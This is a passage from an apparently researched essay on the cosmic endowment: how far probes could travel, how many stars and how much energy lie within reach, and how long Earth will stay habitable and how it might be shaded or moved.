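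The assumed shape of the probe is a bigger problem. Armstrong and Sandberg give every probe a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 35-tonne fission probe made of solid uranium would then be a wire 18 kilometres long. Widening it to 100 square centimetres would shorten it to 180 metres but raise R to more than a hundred. At one square metre, hardly any probe would survive without shielding or a much tougher construction. Heavy probes therefore depend on shielding, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculation.

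Nobody knows how much dust there is between galaxies. *The Impact of Cosmic Dust on Supernova Cosmology* reports that grains about a micrometre across make up at most about a millionth of the universe's critical density, the total density needed to make space flat. *Combined constraints on intergalactic dust from quasar colours* (2012) finds that for grains above about 0.2 micrometres, the limit on their density depends on their size. A grain as dense as rock would have to be larger than these to destroy a probe, with a radius of roughly 5 micrometres if the probe is travelling at 99% of light speed, or 17 micrometres at 50%. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the number of such grains by extending a formula for smaller ones. They think this overstates the danger, since most models of dust inside galaxies have few grains above a micrometre.

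*Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) also notes that there is no theory of how a grain moving near light speed damages a solid. The best calculations are for short trips. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) found that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of the surface of a gram-scale craft travelling to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at a fifth of light speed. Bailer-Jones concludes from their work that a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains, but adds that nobody has done experiments even at 5% to 10% of light speed.

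Space inside a galaxy is much dustier than the space outside it, so Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching straight from the Sun might not work. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way, which would add little time on a cosmic scale. Heat could be another reason for probes to leave the galaxy slowly. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) calculates that a large, fast probe inside a galaxy would lose almost no speed to the gas but absorb tens of megawatts through its hull.

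### Surviving the trip

Even a perfectly shielded probe sent directly to a distant galaxy would have to work after billions of years. Voyager 1 has been running for nearly 50 years, and Bailer-Jones expects it to fail within a few more. At 99% of light speed, only a seventh as much time would pass on board, which helps a little.

Shorter journeys are easier. Ord estimates that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to last millions of years and still be able to brake and build a settlement on arrival. It could survive by resisting damage, repairing itself or carrying spare parts, and a civilization could send several craft in case some failed. Nobody has shown that any machine can repair itself for that long.

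The size of the cosmic endowment depends heavily on how far a craft can travel in one flight. If direct flights across billions of light years fail but hops of a few million light years work, a civilization can still expand at close to its craft's top speed, and it loses little. If even the hops fail, it is limited to the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies out of about 20 billion. That cuts the number of galaxies by a factor of more than 100 million, far more than any plausible change in speed would.

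### The cost of waiting

The region within reach shrinks every year. Its comoving radius is now falling by one light year per year, and since volume goes as the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. Ord estimates the losses from longer delays, which the last column converts into orders of magnitude:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Loss in orders of magnitude |
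|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 0.1 |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 0.7 |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | 8.5 |

The percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2% of light speed, except in the last row. Delay loses about three galaxies a year, which is huge in absolute terms, but as in Bostrom's argument about delay, the proportion is what matters. By Ord's figures, a one-year delay would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Dismantling Mercury without overheating it might take 100,000 years, which would put only about 0.002% of the galaxies out of reach.

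After about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Local Group will be able to reach another group. Expansion will have stretched the distances between galaxy groups by a factor of about 2,750, and light setting out then could cover only 6.3 million comoving light years, about the distance to NGC 300, which Olson identifies as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group. Other groups become isolated at around the same time, and Ord calls the period before this the *era of connection* and the period after it the *era of isolation*. The date is uncertain, with other estimates at 100 and 175 billion years. Slower craft are cut off sooner, after about 80 billion years at 2% of light speed.

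Isolation does not take away what a civilization has already settled. The inhabitants of each group of galaxies can go on using what is there. They simply lose contact with everyone else, and for the most distant settlements this happens before they have even begun. A settlement can signal home only if the outward trip and the returning light together fit within the limit for light. For a craft with average speed v, as a fraction of light speed, Olson writes this condition as R/v + R = r, so the greatest distance from which a signal can get back is:

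R = v r / (1 + v)

A civilization expanding at nearly light speed could receive resources only from settlements within half the radius of the affectable universe, and seven eighths of the volume it settled would lie beyond that distance. At any speed above about 26% of light speed, more than half of the settled volume would be too far away to send anything back. Olson applies this limit to a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet and gathers resources elsewhere to protect it. It would have no reason to build settlements that could send nothing back, so it could use at most an eighth of the affectable universe.

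## How much matter and starlight lies within that distance

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Its total mass-energy (mass and energy added together using E = mc²) is around 10^53 kg, or 10^70 joules, and its galaxies give off about 4×10^46 watts of starlight. The estimates for mass and starlight agree with other measurements to within a factor of about two, but the star count is too high. The true number is probably about 3×10^20, which is below Ord's range.

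### Weighing the affectable universe

Space is very nearly flat, so the average density of the universe must be very close to the critical density. General relativity ties that density to the expansion rate:

ρ = 3H₀² / 8πG

Ord's value for H₀ gives 8.7×10^-27 kg per cubic metre, equivalent to about five hydrogen atoms. A sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years has a volume of 1.6×10^79 cubic metres, so the affectable universe contains 1.4×10^53 kg, or 1.2×10^70 joules. Very little of this is in stars:

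| Component | Share of the total | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy | 69% | 9.5×10^52 kg |
| Dark matter | 26% | 3.6×10^52 kg |
| Ordinary matter, including stars | 4.9% | 6.8×10^51 kg |
| Stars | 0.23% | 3.2×10^50 kg |

The first three shares come from fitting the standard cosmological model to observations, mainly of the radiation left over from the early universe. The mass in stars comes from surveys of galaxies.

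### Counting the stars

One such survey is Galaxy And Mass Assembly, or GAMA, which covered about 230 square degrees of sky and measured reliable distances for nearly 200,000 galaxies. Astronomers estimate the mass of a galaxy's stars from its brightness and colour. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022) adds up these estimates and finds 297 million solar masses of stars per cubic megaparsec, a cube 3.26 million light years on each side. The affectable universe has a volume of 5.4×10^11 cubic megaparsecs, so it contains 1.6×10^20 solar masses of stars. If the average star has half the Sun's mass, as Ord assumes, there are about 3.2×10^20 stars.

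The paper puts the uncertainty in the mass at about 21%. The largest part, 18%, comes from converting light into mass, and very little comes from counting galaxies. Not knowing exactly what mix of large and small stars forms when gas collapses adds 8%, and the chance that the surveyed regions are unusually rich or poor in galaxies adds 6.5%. The paper raises its result by 16% to match a region more than twenty times larger, which suggests that the surveyed regions are a little poor. Stars outside galaxies probably add less than 5%.

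The average mass of a star is less certain. Estimates of total stellar mass usually include the remnants of dead stars, and excluding them would lower the number of shining stars, while a larger proportion of very small stars would raise it. But no plausible average would give 10^23 stars. Dividing 1.6×10^20 solar masses among that many would leave each with less than twice the mass of Jupiter, far too little to fuse hydrogen. If 10^23 stars averaged half a solar mass, their total mass would be 10^53 kg, about 15 times that of all the ordinary matter in the affectable universe and more than twice that of all its matter, including dark matter.

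Even the bottom of Ord's range, 10^21 stars, looks high, because the stars would have to average about 0.16 solar masses, only twice the minimum for a star. Ord does not explain where the range comes from. Multiplying 20 billion galaxies by the 250 billion stars that Armstrong and Sandberg give for the Milky Way produces 5×10^21, which is within the range, but most galaxies are much smaller than the Milky Way. A total of 3.2×10^20 stars averages fewer than 20 billion per galaxy.

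### Adding up the starlight

Ord's figure for starlight equals the light of about a billion galaxies as bright as the Milky Way. This fits the lower count of 3.2×10^20 stars, which would fill 1.3 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, but not the count of 10^23. To give the same light, that many stars would have to average a thousandth of the Sun's brightness.

Driver, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)*, combined observations of about 220,000 galaxies in 21 wavelength bands, from the far ultraviolet to the far infrared. They found that galaxies now generate about 1.5×10^35 watts per cubic megaparsec, with an uncertainty of 20%. Over the whole affectable universe, that comes to 8×10^46 watts, twice Ord's figure.

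Part of the difference may come from dust. Dust inside galaxies absorbs much of their starlight, especially ultraviolet, and re-emits the energy as infrared, so a survey limited to visible and near-infrared light misses some of it. An earlier paper from the same survey, *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2014), studied 3,727 nearby galaxies and found an observed output of 8.5×10^34 watts per cubic megaparsec, or 1.12×10^35 after correcting for dust. These values give totals of 4.6×10^46 and 6.1×10^46 watts. A Dyson swarm would collect a star's light before dust between the stars could absorb it, so the corrected figure and the full-spectrum one are better estimates of what a civilization could capture. They raise Ord's total by 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude.

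The total is also falling. Driver and colleagues found that galaxies generated 2.5×10^35 watts per cubic megaparsec about 2.3 billion years ago, so output has dropped by roughly 40% since then. Most of the affectable universe would take many billions of years to reach, and its galaxies would probably be fainter by then. The range of 4×10^46 to 8×10^46 watts is the present output, and the energy stock needs a separate calculation.

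### Why galaxy counts mislead

Estimates of the number of galaxies in the observable universe range from a few hundred billion to two trillion. This disagreement hardly affects the estimated size of the cosmic endowment, because the disputed galaxies are so small.

The figure of two trillion galaxies comes from Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications*. They took published counts of galaxies by mass at different periods of cosmic history and extended the fitted curves to galaxies too faint to see, down to a million solar masses. Two ways of adding up the results gave 2.8 trillion and 1.2 trillion, so they took the average. Direct counts from the deepest images would give only about a tenth as many.

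Most of those two trillion galaxies no longer exist as separate objects. We see distant regions as they were long ago, when the universe had many more small galaxies, and about two-thirds of the total are so distant that we would see them as they were in roughly the first billion years after the Big Bang. Many have since merged or been torn apart. Conselice and colleagues found that the number of galaxies in a given comoving volume has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe. Their fitted formula gives 0.032 galaxies per cubic megaparsec today. Ord uses the same density to calculate that there are 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe and about 400 billion in the observable universe as it is now.

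Even the present number is uncertain. Conselice and colleagues also calculated that the region they studied would contain about 280 billion galaxies if galaxies were as common throughout it as GAMA found them to be nearby. The affectable universe has about a sixth of that region's volume, so at the same density it would contain nearly 50 billion galaxies, almost three times Ord's count. The choice of minimum size matters even more, since lowering the cutoff from a million solar masses to 100,000 would multiply the two trillion by about seven.

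Using the lower cutoff adds little to the estimated resources. If it also multiplied today's 17.5 billion galaxies by seven, the affectable universe would gain about 100 billion galaxies of less than a million solar masses each. Together they would contain at most 10^17 solar masses of stars, less than a thousandth of the total.

Observations of small galaxies support this. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022) extended the survey's galaxy count to masses less than a tenth of the earlier limit. The number of galaxies was still rising at the faintest level, but the total mass in stars barely changed. Conselice and colleagues likewise found that the faintest galaxies dominate the count but add little to the glow of the night sky.

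Astronomers can also measure that glow directly, which would reveal a large population of unseen stars even if no one could pick out their galaxies. This is difficult near Earth because dust in the inner solar system scatters sunlight, so astronomers have used New Horizons, the spacecraft that flew past Pluto in 2015. An early analysis found about twice as much light as known galaxies could explain. In *New Horizons Spacecraft Answers Question* (2021), the Space Telescope Science Institute first presented this result as evidence against there being two trillion galaxies, then issued a correction saying that the observations limit the total light from galaxies, not their number.

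The excess has since shrunk. Postman, Lauer and colleagues (2024), in *New Synoptic Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background with New Horizons*, measured 16 dark patches of sky from the spacecraft when it was 57 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. They found a background of 11.2 ± 1.7 nanowatts per square metre per steradian, of which known types of galaxies account for 8.2 ± 1.2. The remaining 3.0 ± 2.0 is not significantly different from zero. According to the Space Telescope Science Institute's *New Horizons Measurements Shed New Light on the Darkness of the Universe* (2024), the earlier work had underestimated the amount of Milky Way light that dust scattered into the camera.

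There could still be some extra light, but even if the true remainder were two standard errors above the measured value, it would be about 7 units, less than the light from galaxies already in the estimate. The background includes light from most of cosmic history, so it does not measure today's output, but it does make it unlikely that a hidden population of stars would change the endowment by an order of magnitude.

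### Why published endowments differ

Most published counts of reachable galaxies and stars agree when based on the same speed and density. The next table combines Ord's figure of 17.5 billion galaxies and GAMA's stellar mass with the distances for sustained and coasting travel.

| Travel | Share of the affectable universe's volume | Galaxies | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 100% | 1.8×10^10 | 3.2×10^20 |
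| Launched at 99% of light speed, then coasting | 53% | 9×10^9 | 1.7×10^20 |
| 50%, sustained | 12.5% | 2.2×10^9 | 4×10^19 |
| Launched at 80%, then coasting | 10% | 1.7×10^9 | 3×10^19 |
| Launched at 50%, then coasting | 1.5% | 2.6×10^8 | 5×10^18 |
| 10%, sustained | 0.1% | 1.8×10^7 | 3×10^17 |

Armstrong and Sandberg's largest count is about 4 billion galaxies, for probes that leave at 99% of light speed and then coast. Ord's count of 20 billion is the number that light could reach. Light's greater range accounts for a factor of 1.9, Armstrong and Sandberg's lower density of galaxies for another 2.2, and rounding for the rest. The lower density has almost no effect on the estimate of resources, because the galaxies Armstrong and Sandberg leave out are mostly small.

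For stars, the EA Forum's entry cites a range of 10^18 to 10^20. That is close to the table's figures for coasting craft, which could reach 5×10^18 stars if launched at half of light speed and 1.7×10^20 if launched at 99%. Sustained speeds of about 15% and 68% of light speed would give the two ends of the range. Arbital gives 4×10^20 without a derivation or a speed. That is within about 25% of the total for the whole affectable universe, so it makes sense only for craft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Ord's estimate of 10^21 to 10^23 is the only one that no choice of speed can explain, because it exceeds the number of stars that could be reached even at light speed.

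### How much of the matter is usable

Most of what a civilization could reach may be useless to it, because nobody knows how to extract energy from dark energy or do anything useful with dark matter. Ord notes that dark energy, if it could be extracted, would dwarf every other source, because its total increases without limit as space expands. Dark matter is hard to collect or even hold in place because it barely interacts with ordinary matter except through gravity.

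Most ordinary matter is thin, hot gas between the galaxies. According to Ord, this gas and dark matter together make up 98% of all matter. The gas has roughly the average density of ordinary matter in the universe, which is about one hydrogen atom per four cubic metres. Collecting a kilogram of it would mean sweeping a volume larger than the Sun. This gets harder with time, because the gas becomes eight times thinner whenever the expansion of space doubles distances. Gravity has already gathered the other 2% of matter, about 8.5×10^50 kg. Stars make up more than a third of that, and most of the rest is presumably gas in and around galaxies.

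Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Even if a star fused all its hydrogen into helium, it would release only about 0.5% of its mass, because the reaction turns 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy and stars are roughly 70% hydrogen.

That figure seems too low. It is right for the steady part of the Sun's life, since ten billion years at the present brightness would radiate away 0.07% of the Sun's mass. But the Sun will fuse much more hydrogen later, as a red giant. It will end as a white dwarf, a dense remnant with about half its present mass and almost no hydrogen, which implies that it will radiate roughly 0.25% of its mass in total. Small red dwarfs eventually radiate close to 0.5%, because gas circulates through the whole star and carries fresh hydrogen to the core until nearly all of it has burned. If such stars made up a quarter of all stellar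 mass, they alone would bring the average above 0.1%.

The light that galaxies have already emitted also suggests that 0.1% is a low estimate rather than a ceiling. If galaxies had shone at today's rate since the Big Bang, as measured by Driver and colleagues, they would have radiated the equivalent of 0.12% of their stars' present mass, and they were brighter in the past. This comparison is rough, because some of that light came from stars that have since died and thrown off much of their mass. A range of 0.1% to 0.5% gives 3×10^64 to 1.5×10^65 joules of starlight, and stars that have yet to form would add to it.

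### Energy from black holes

Matter falling into a black hole can release much more energy than fusion. It usually spirals inwards through a disc of hot gas, where friction turns its orbital energy into heat and light. This continues until the matter reaches the smallest stable orbit, after which it plunges into the hole and gives off little more. For a black hole that does not spin, general relativity gives the share of the matter's mass that escapes as energy:

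1 − √(8/9) = 5.7%

This is more than ten times what a star could release by fusing all its hydrogen. A spinning black hole can release even more, up to a theoretical maximum of 42%. The process already occurs in many galaxies, where black holes have bright discs, but nobody has shown how to move stars or gas into such a disc on purpose and collect the light. Ord concedes that there would be serious engineering obstacles.

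The energy stock of the affectable universe therefore depends on the technology as well as the amount of matter:

| Source | Mass | Share converted | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | 3.2×10^50 kg | 0.1% to 0.5% | 3×10^64 to 1.5×10^65 J |
| Stars dropped into black holes | 3.2×10^50 kg | 5.7% | 1.6×10^66 J |
| The same, plus other matter that gravity has gathered | 8.5×10^50 kg | 5.7% | 4×10^66 J |
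| All ordinary matter dropped into black holes | 6.8×10^51 kg | 5.7% | 3.5×10^67 J |
| All ordinary matter converted completely | 6.8×10^51 kg | 100% | 6×10^68 J |
| All matter, including dark matter | 4.2×10^52 kg | 100% | 4×10^69 J |
| Everything, including today's dark energy | 1.4×10^53 kg | 100% | 1.2×10^70 J |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count the same matter several times. If a civilization had only slower craft, each figure would shrink in proportion to the volume the civilization could reach.

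The stock of starlight is between five and six orders of magnitude smaller than the total mass-energy. The first four rows require no new physics, though gathering the intergalactic gas for the fourth may never be practical. Without that gas, the range from starlight to black holes covers about two orders of magnitude. The last three rows are limits on what exists, and no known technology comes close to them.

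Arriving late would also matter less to a civilization that could get energy by feeding matter to black holes. A civilization that can use only starlight permanently loses the light that stars emit before it arrives. But a star that has burned all its hydrogen has turned only about 0.5% of its mass into light. It may also have blown off a good deal of gas, but most of that gas would stay in the galaxy. Nearly all of the matter that could fuel black holes would therefore still be there, even after the stars had gone out.

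## How long Earth will stay habitable

The Sun will burn steadily for about another five billion years, but if nobody intervenes, Earth will become too hot for plants, or have too little carbon dioxide for them, well before that. Earth's *habitable lifespan* is the time left before this happens. Bostrom put it at about a billion years. The latest estimates for land plants mostly fall between 1.3 and 1.9 billion years, although the air would probably become unbreathable or the climate intolerable for people sooner.

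### Why plants could starve

As the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, its core becomes denser and hotter, and it shines more brightly. Wessels (2017), in *The 'Earth Rocket'*, gives the increase as about 10% per billion years. The extra sunlight warms Earth directly. It also changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, through a cycle that moves carbon between air and rock:

1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide.
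2. The gas dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks. This is *weathering*, and rivers carry its products to the sea.
3. Sea creatures use those products to make shells of calcium carbonate, which sink to the seabed.
4. Moving plates drag the carbonate into the mantle, where heat turns it back into silicate rock and frees the carbon dioxide.

A brighter Sun warms the Earth, and warmer rain weathers rock faster. This weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cancels some of the warming. The cycle takes about half a million years to respond, according to *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026), so it easily keeps up with the Sun's brightening.

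If weathering responds strongly to temperature, Earth stays cool but plants run out of carbon dioxide. If it responds weakly, plants have enough carbon dioxide but eventually overheat. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, use a standard formula for the rate of weathering, W:

W/W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

Here T is Earth's average surface temperature, p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the subscript 0 marks pre-industrial values. Tₑ is the warming that would multiply weathering by e (about 2.7), and β measures how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide. Over long periods, weathering has to remove carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If volcanic output stays the same, W/W₀ must equal 1, and the formula becomes:

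p/p₀ = e^(−(T − T₀)/(βTₑ))

The outcome therefore depends on β times Tₑ. The values in an influential study from 1992 (β = 0.25 and Tₑ = 13.7°C) give a product of 3.4°C, so by the time Earth had warmed by 10°C, soil carbon dioxide would have fallen by a factor of 18. Newer values, fitted to evidence about past climates (β = 0.41 and Tₑ = 31°C), give 12.7°C, so the same warming would reduce soil carbon dioxide by slightly more than half.

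### Estimates from 1982 to 2025

Lovelock and Whitfield estimated in 1982 that plants had only 100 million years left. They assumed that plants need at least 150 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air, which now contains more than 400 ppm. The 150 ppm minimum was the accepted limit for C3 photosynthesis, the most common kind, which trees, wheat and rice use.

In 1992, Caldeira and Kasting raised the estimate of how long plants will have enough carbon dioxide to 900 million years. They accounted for C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, which concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on about 10 ppm. They also calculated that Earth's average temperature would pass 50°C, which was then the accepted heat limit for plants, in about 1.5 billion years.

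Most studies over the next three decades estimated that Earth would stay habitable for another 0.5 to 1.3 billion years. They agree partly because, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out, many used Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or one with the same origins, and most also assumed that weathering responds strongly to temperature.

Graham and colleagues revised both the weathering response and the limits for plants. Most recent data put Tₑ at 30 to 40°C, which means weathering responds much more weakly to temperature. In their model, C4 plants survive down to 2.9 ppm of CO₂, and some real plants survive at even lower levels. They also raised the heat limit to 65°C. A shrub from Death Valley photosynthesizes at close to its top rate at 50°C, so the old limit was too low. The evidence for 65°C is thinner. It comes from a grass on geothermal ground that stayed healthy for weeks with its roots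 at that temperature for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a virus-infected fungus. A planet that averaged 65°C day and night would be much harder on plants, though its poles and mountains would be cooler.

Plants also affect the cycle. Their roots help keep carbon dioxide in the soil at about ten times its level in the air, which speeds up weathering. As plants decline, weathering slows and removes less carbon dioxide from the air. With the newer weathering values, carbon dioxide stops falling about 1.1 billion years from now and rises for a while, so plants never starve. Heat kills them after about 1.6 billion years if their limit is 50°C, or up to 1.86 billion if it is 65°C. With the 1992 values, they starve after 1.3 billion years. Graham and colleagues consider overheating more likely but cannot rule out starvation, since one recent study of clays found that weathering responds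 strongly to temperature (Tₑ of about 12°C).

Their model left out weathering on the seabed and assumed constant volcanic output. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) accounted for seabed weathering and changes in volcanic output. The estimate changes little if seabed weathering responds weakly to warmth. If it responds much more strongly than weathering on land, plants run out of the carbon dioxide they need about 1.5 billion years from now, about 300 million years sooner than in the earlier model.

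Changes in volcanic output are a bigger worry. Zhu and colleagues simulated 10,000 futures for each of six patterns of random variation in that output. With small variations, fewer than 1% of the runs ended within 800 million years. With the largest, 84% did, but that pattern often shut volcanoes down almost completely, which may be a fault of the model. For variations like those of the past billion years, Zhu and colleagues say only that the chance of plants lasting less than a billion years is below 50%, which is weak support for the word "unlikely" in their title. But these runs assumed the strong seabed response, which already leaves plants short of carbon dioxide, so the overall risk should be lower.

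### A three-dimensional climate model

All of these estimates use climate models that treat Earth as a single point, a column of air or a set of latitude bands. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model, which calculates winds, clouds and rain across the globe, and found that the simpler models generally overestimate how much a brighter Sun would warm Earth. They ran 29 simulations with different amounts of sunlight and carbon dioxide. They considered two extremes, one in which carbon dioxide never changes and one in which it falls just fast enough to keep the temperature constant, but did not model weathering.

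| Billions of years from now | Sunlight compared with today | Average temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide if the temperature stays at about 15°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15°C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 23°C | 135 ppm |
| 1.0 | 1.09 | 28°C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 36°C | 6 ppm |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 75°C | 0.45 ppm |

If carbon dioxide stays constant, Earth reaches 50°C in 1.68 billion years and 65°C in 1.87 billion. If the temperature stays constant, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm in 1.35 billion years, to Graham and colleagues' limit of 2.9 ppm in 1.64 billion, and to 1 ppm in 1.84 billion.

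The 1 ppm limit is tentative. Haqq-Misra and Wolf chose it with two groups in mind: plants such as cacti, some of which can recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and water plants that can use bicarbonate dissolved in the sea. They call for laboratory work on how both would cope.

The dates when Earth would pass 50°C and 65°C are also less precise than they look. Both match a straight line between the simulations at 1.5 and 2 billion years, but the climate may not warm so evenly. In the simulations, it warms by 39°C in that interval, after only 8°C in the previous half billion years, and an earlier version of the same model jumped to a hot state when sunlight was 12.5% stronger than today. If most of the warming came in such a jump, Earth could pass both temperatures at almost the same time, and possibly before 1.68 billion years.

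### Oceans, oxygen and people

The loss of the oceans could end plant life before starvation or heat does. In a *moist greenhouse*, water vapour rises into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. In a *runaway greenhouse*, Earth absorbs more energy than a wet atmosphere can radiate away, and the oceans evaporate. In one three-dimensional model, the runaway starts 1.1 billion years from now. In another, Earth stays stable until about 2.19 billion years from now. If the earlier date is right, most estimated dates for the end of land plants are too late.

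Oxygen may run out first. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with different settings, kept the 4,787 runs that roughly reproduced the present, and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1% of today's level for 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. It stayed above 10% for almost as long, 1.05 billion years, because the final collapse is fast. Oxygen falls mainly because heat and a shortage of carbon dioxide reduce photosynthesis. In the model, weathering responds to temperature more strongly than most recent data suggest, so the collapse could come later.

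People could not breathe air with a tenth of today's oxygen, and they would be in trouble well before it fell that far. The limits for people and plants therefore differ:

| Limit | Billions of years from now | What it would end |
|---|---|---|
| C3 plants starve | 0.5 to 0.8 | Wheat, rice and most trees |
| Oxygen falls below a tenth of today's level | 1.05 | Humans and most other animals |
| A runaway greenhouse begins | 1.1 to 2.19 or later | Nearly all life on the surface |
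| C4 plants starve | 1.35 to 1.64 | Most remaining land plants |
| Average temperature passes 50°C, then 65°C | 1.68 to 1.87 | The hardiest land plants |

Heat would affect people earlier than these dates suggest. Long spells above 40°C kill many kinds of mammal, according to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*, and humidity makes them more dangerous. In about 250 million years the continents will merge into one, Pangaea Ultima. Alex Farnsworth and colleagues predict in *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* that volcanic carbon dioxide and a brighter Sun (by 2.5%, according to Eos, an Earth science magazine) will make much of this land too hot for mammals to survive. Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction* reports that up to 92% of Earth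 could become uninhabitable for them.

The remaining 8% might be enough for people, who could also cool their buildings. If oxygen lasted and carbon dioxide stayed at 400 ppm, the polar regions would probably remain livable for more than a billion years. Without technology, either heat or a lack of oxygen would make Earth uninhabitable for humans in roughly a billion years. Plants may survive for roughly 1.5 billion years or more.

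### Replacing carbon dioxide and shading Earth

All these dates assume that nobody intervenes, but a society that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare.

Keeping plants supplied with carbon dioxide would be easier than keeping Earth cool. Volcanoes release about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If warmth tripled the rate at which weathering removes it, people could make up the difference by adding 660 million tonnes a year, less than 2% of what they emit now. They could get it by heating limestone, which weathering would keep replacing. But the added carbon dioxide would warm the planet further. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, Earth with 180 ppm of carbon dioxide averages 31°C when the Sun is 1.5 billion years older, and 72°C when it is 2 billion years older. People would eventually have to reduce the sunlight reaching Earth as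 well.

The usual proposal is a sunshade near the *inner Lagrange point*, about 1.5 million km from Earth toward the Sun, where an object can orbit the Sun in step with Earth. Skoglund and Mustill (2025), in *Starshades as technosignatures in direct imaging phase curves*, argue that shading a planet is easier than altering its star and more predictable than managing its climate.

Gaidos (2017), in *Transit Detection of a "Starshade" at the Inner Lagrange Point*, calculates that a shade blocking 30% of the sunlight would take between 5×10^10 and 2.5×10^12 kg of material. The upper figure is about 50 times the mass of Itokawa, an asteroid roughly half a kilometre long. The range is wide mainly because the mass depends on how hard sunlight would push on the shade. A film that bends light just enough to miss Earth is under much less pressure than a mirror, so it can be thinner and sit closer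 to Earth. Blocking 30% would be enough to keep sunlight at today's level until the Sun was 43% brighter, about 3.5 billion years from now.

Taube and Seifritz (2008), in *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive*, designed a shade for when the Sun is 84% brighter, which they expect in a little over 5 billion years. The shade is a disc with a radius of 16,000 km, 46% of it opaque. If it were one millimetre thick, it would contain 370 cubic kilometres of material. Made of aluminium, it would weigh about 10^15 kg, or 400 times as much as Gaidos's heaviest version, mainly because the foil is so thick. Skoglund and Mustill also prefer a heavy shade because it would survive collisions better.

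Besides limiting heat, a shade could prevent the long-term decline in oxygen. When Ozaki and Reinhard ran their model with constant sunlight, as if Earth had a perfect shade, that decline disappeared. Volcanoes and drifting continents would still disturb the climate, but operators could adjust the shade to compensate. Taube and Seifritz suggest varying its transparency so that some regions get more light than others.

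If Earth were shaded to keep its sunlight at today's level as the Sun brightens, its share of the Sun's light would fall. Once the Sun was 84% brighter, that share would be 54% of what it is today.

### Moving Earth

Moving Earth farther from the Sun could also protect it from the heat. In *Astronomical engineering* (2001), Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams expect the Sun to be 2.2 times as bright in 6.3 billion years. Earth would then have to be 1.5 times as far from the Sun as it is now to receive the same sunlight as today. Moving it there would take 8.7×10^32 joules. They propose taking this energy from Jupiter by steering an icy body about 100 km across past Earth and then past Jupiter. Each time the body passed Earth, it would pull Earth forward slightly and widen its orbit, then regain the energy it had lost when it passed Jupiter. Earth would need about a million flybys, one every 6,000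 years on average.

Steering takes little power. Korycansky and colleagues estimate 10^23 joules per flyby, which over 6,000 years averages half a trillion watts, less than 3% of the world's present energy supply. Safety is a much greater problem. The body would pass about 10,000 km from Earth's centre, and its arrival time would have to be right to within 10 to 100 seconds. A collision would kill all life on Earth, except perhaps bacteria. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million flybys, the chance of a collision on each one would have to be below one in 100 million. The Moon would also probably drift away unless extra flybys brought it along.

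Wessels proposes using Earth as a rocket by throwing some of its mass into space, and finds that there is enough mass for several billion years. Slowly moving Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun requires a total change in speed of about 5.5 km per second. If the material left at 100 km per second, Earth would lose about 5% of its mass. This method is much cruder than the flybys, but it needs nothing from beyond Earth. Star lifting would take far more power than Earth could supply. Scoggins and Kipping estimated that keeping the Sun from brightening would take 0.033% of the Sun's output, which is about 700,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

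### Artificial light

Sunshades and modest changes of orbit will not be enough to keep Earth habitable once the Sun becomes a red giant. Taube and Seifritz cite a model in which the Sun becomes 2,730 times as bright as today and swells past Earth's present orbit. They propose moving Earth to 50 times its present distance from the Sun and lighting it artificially on the way.

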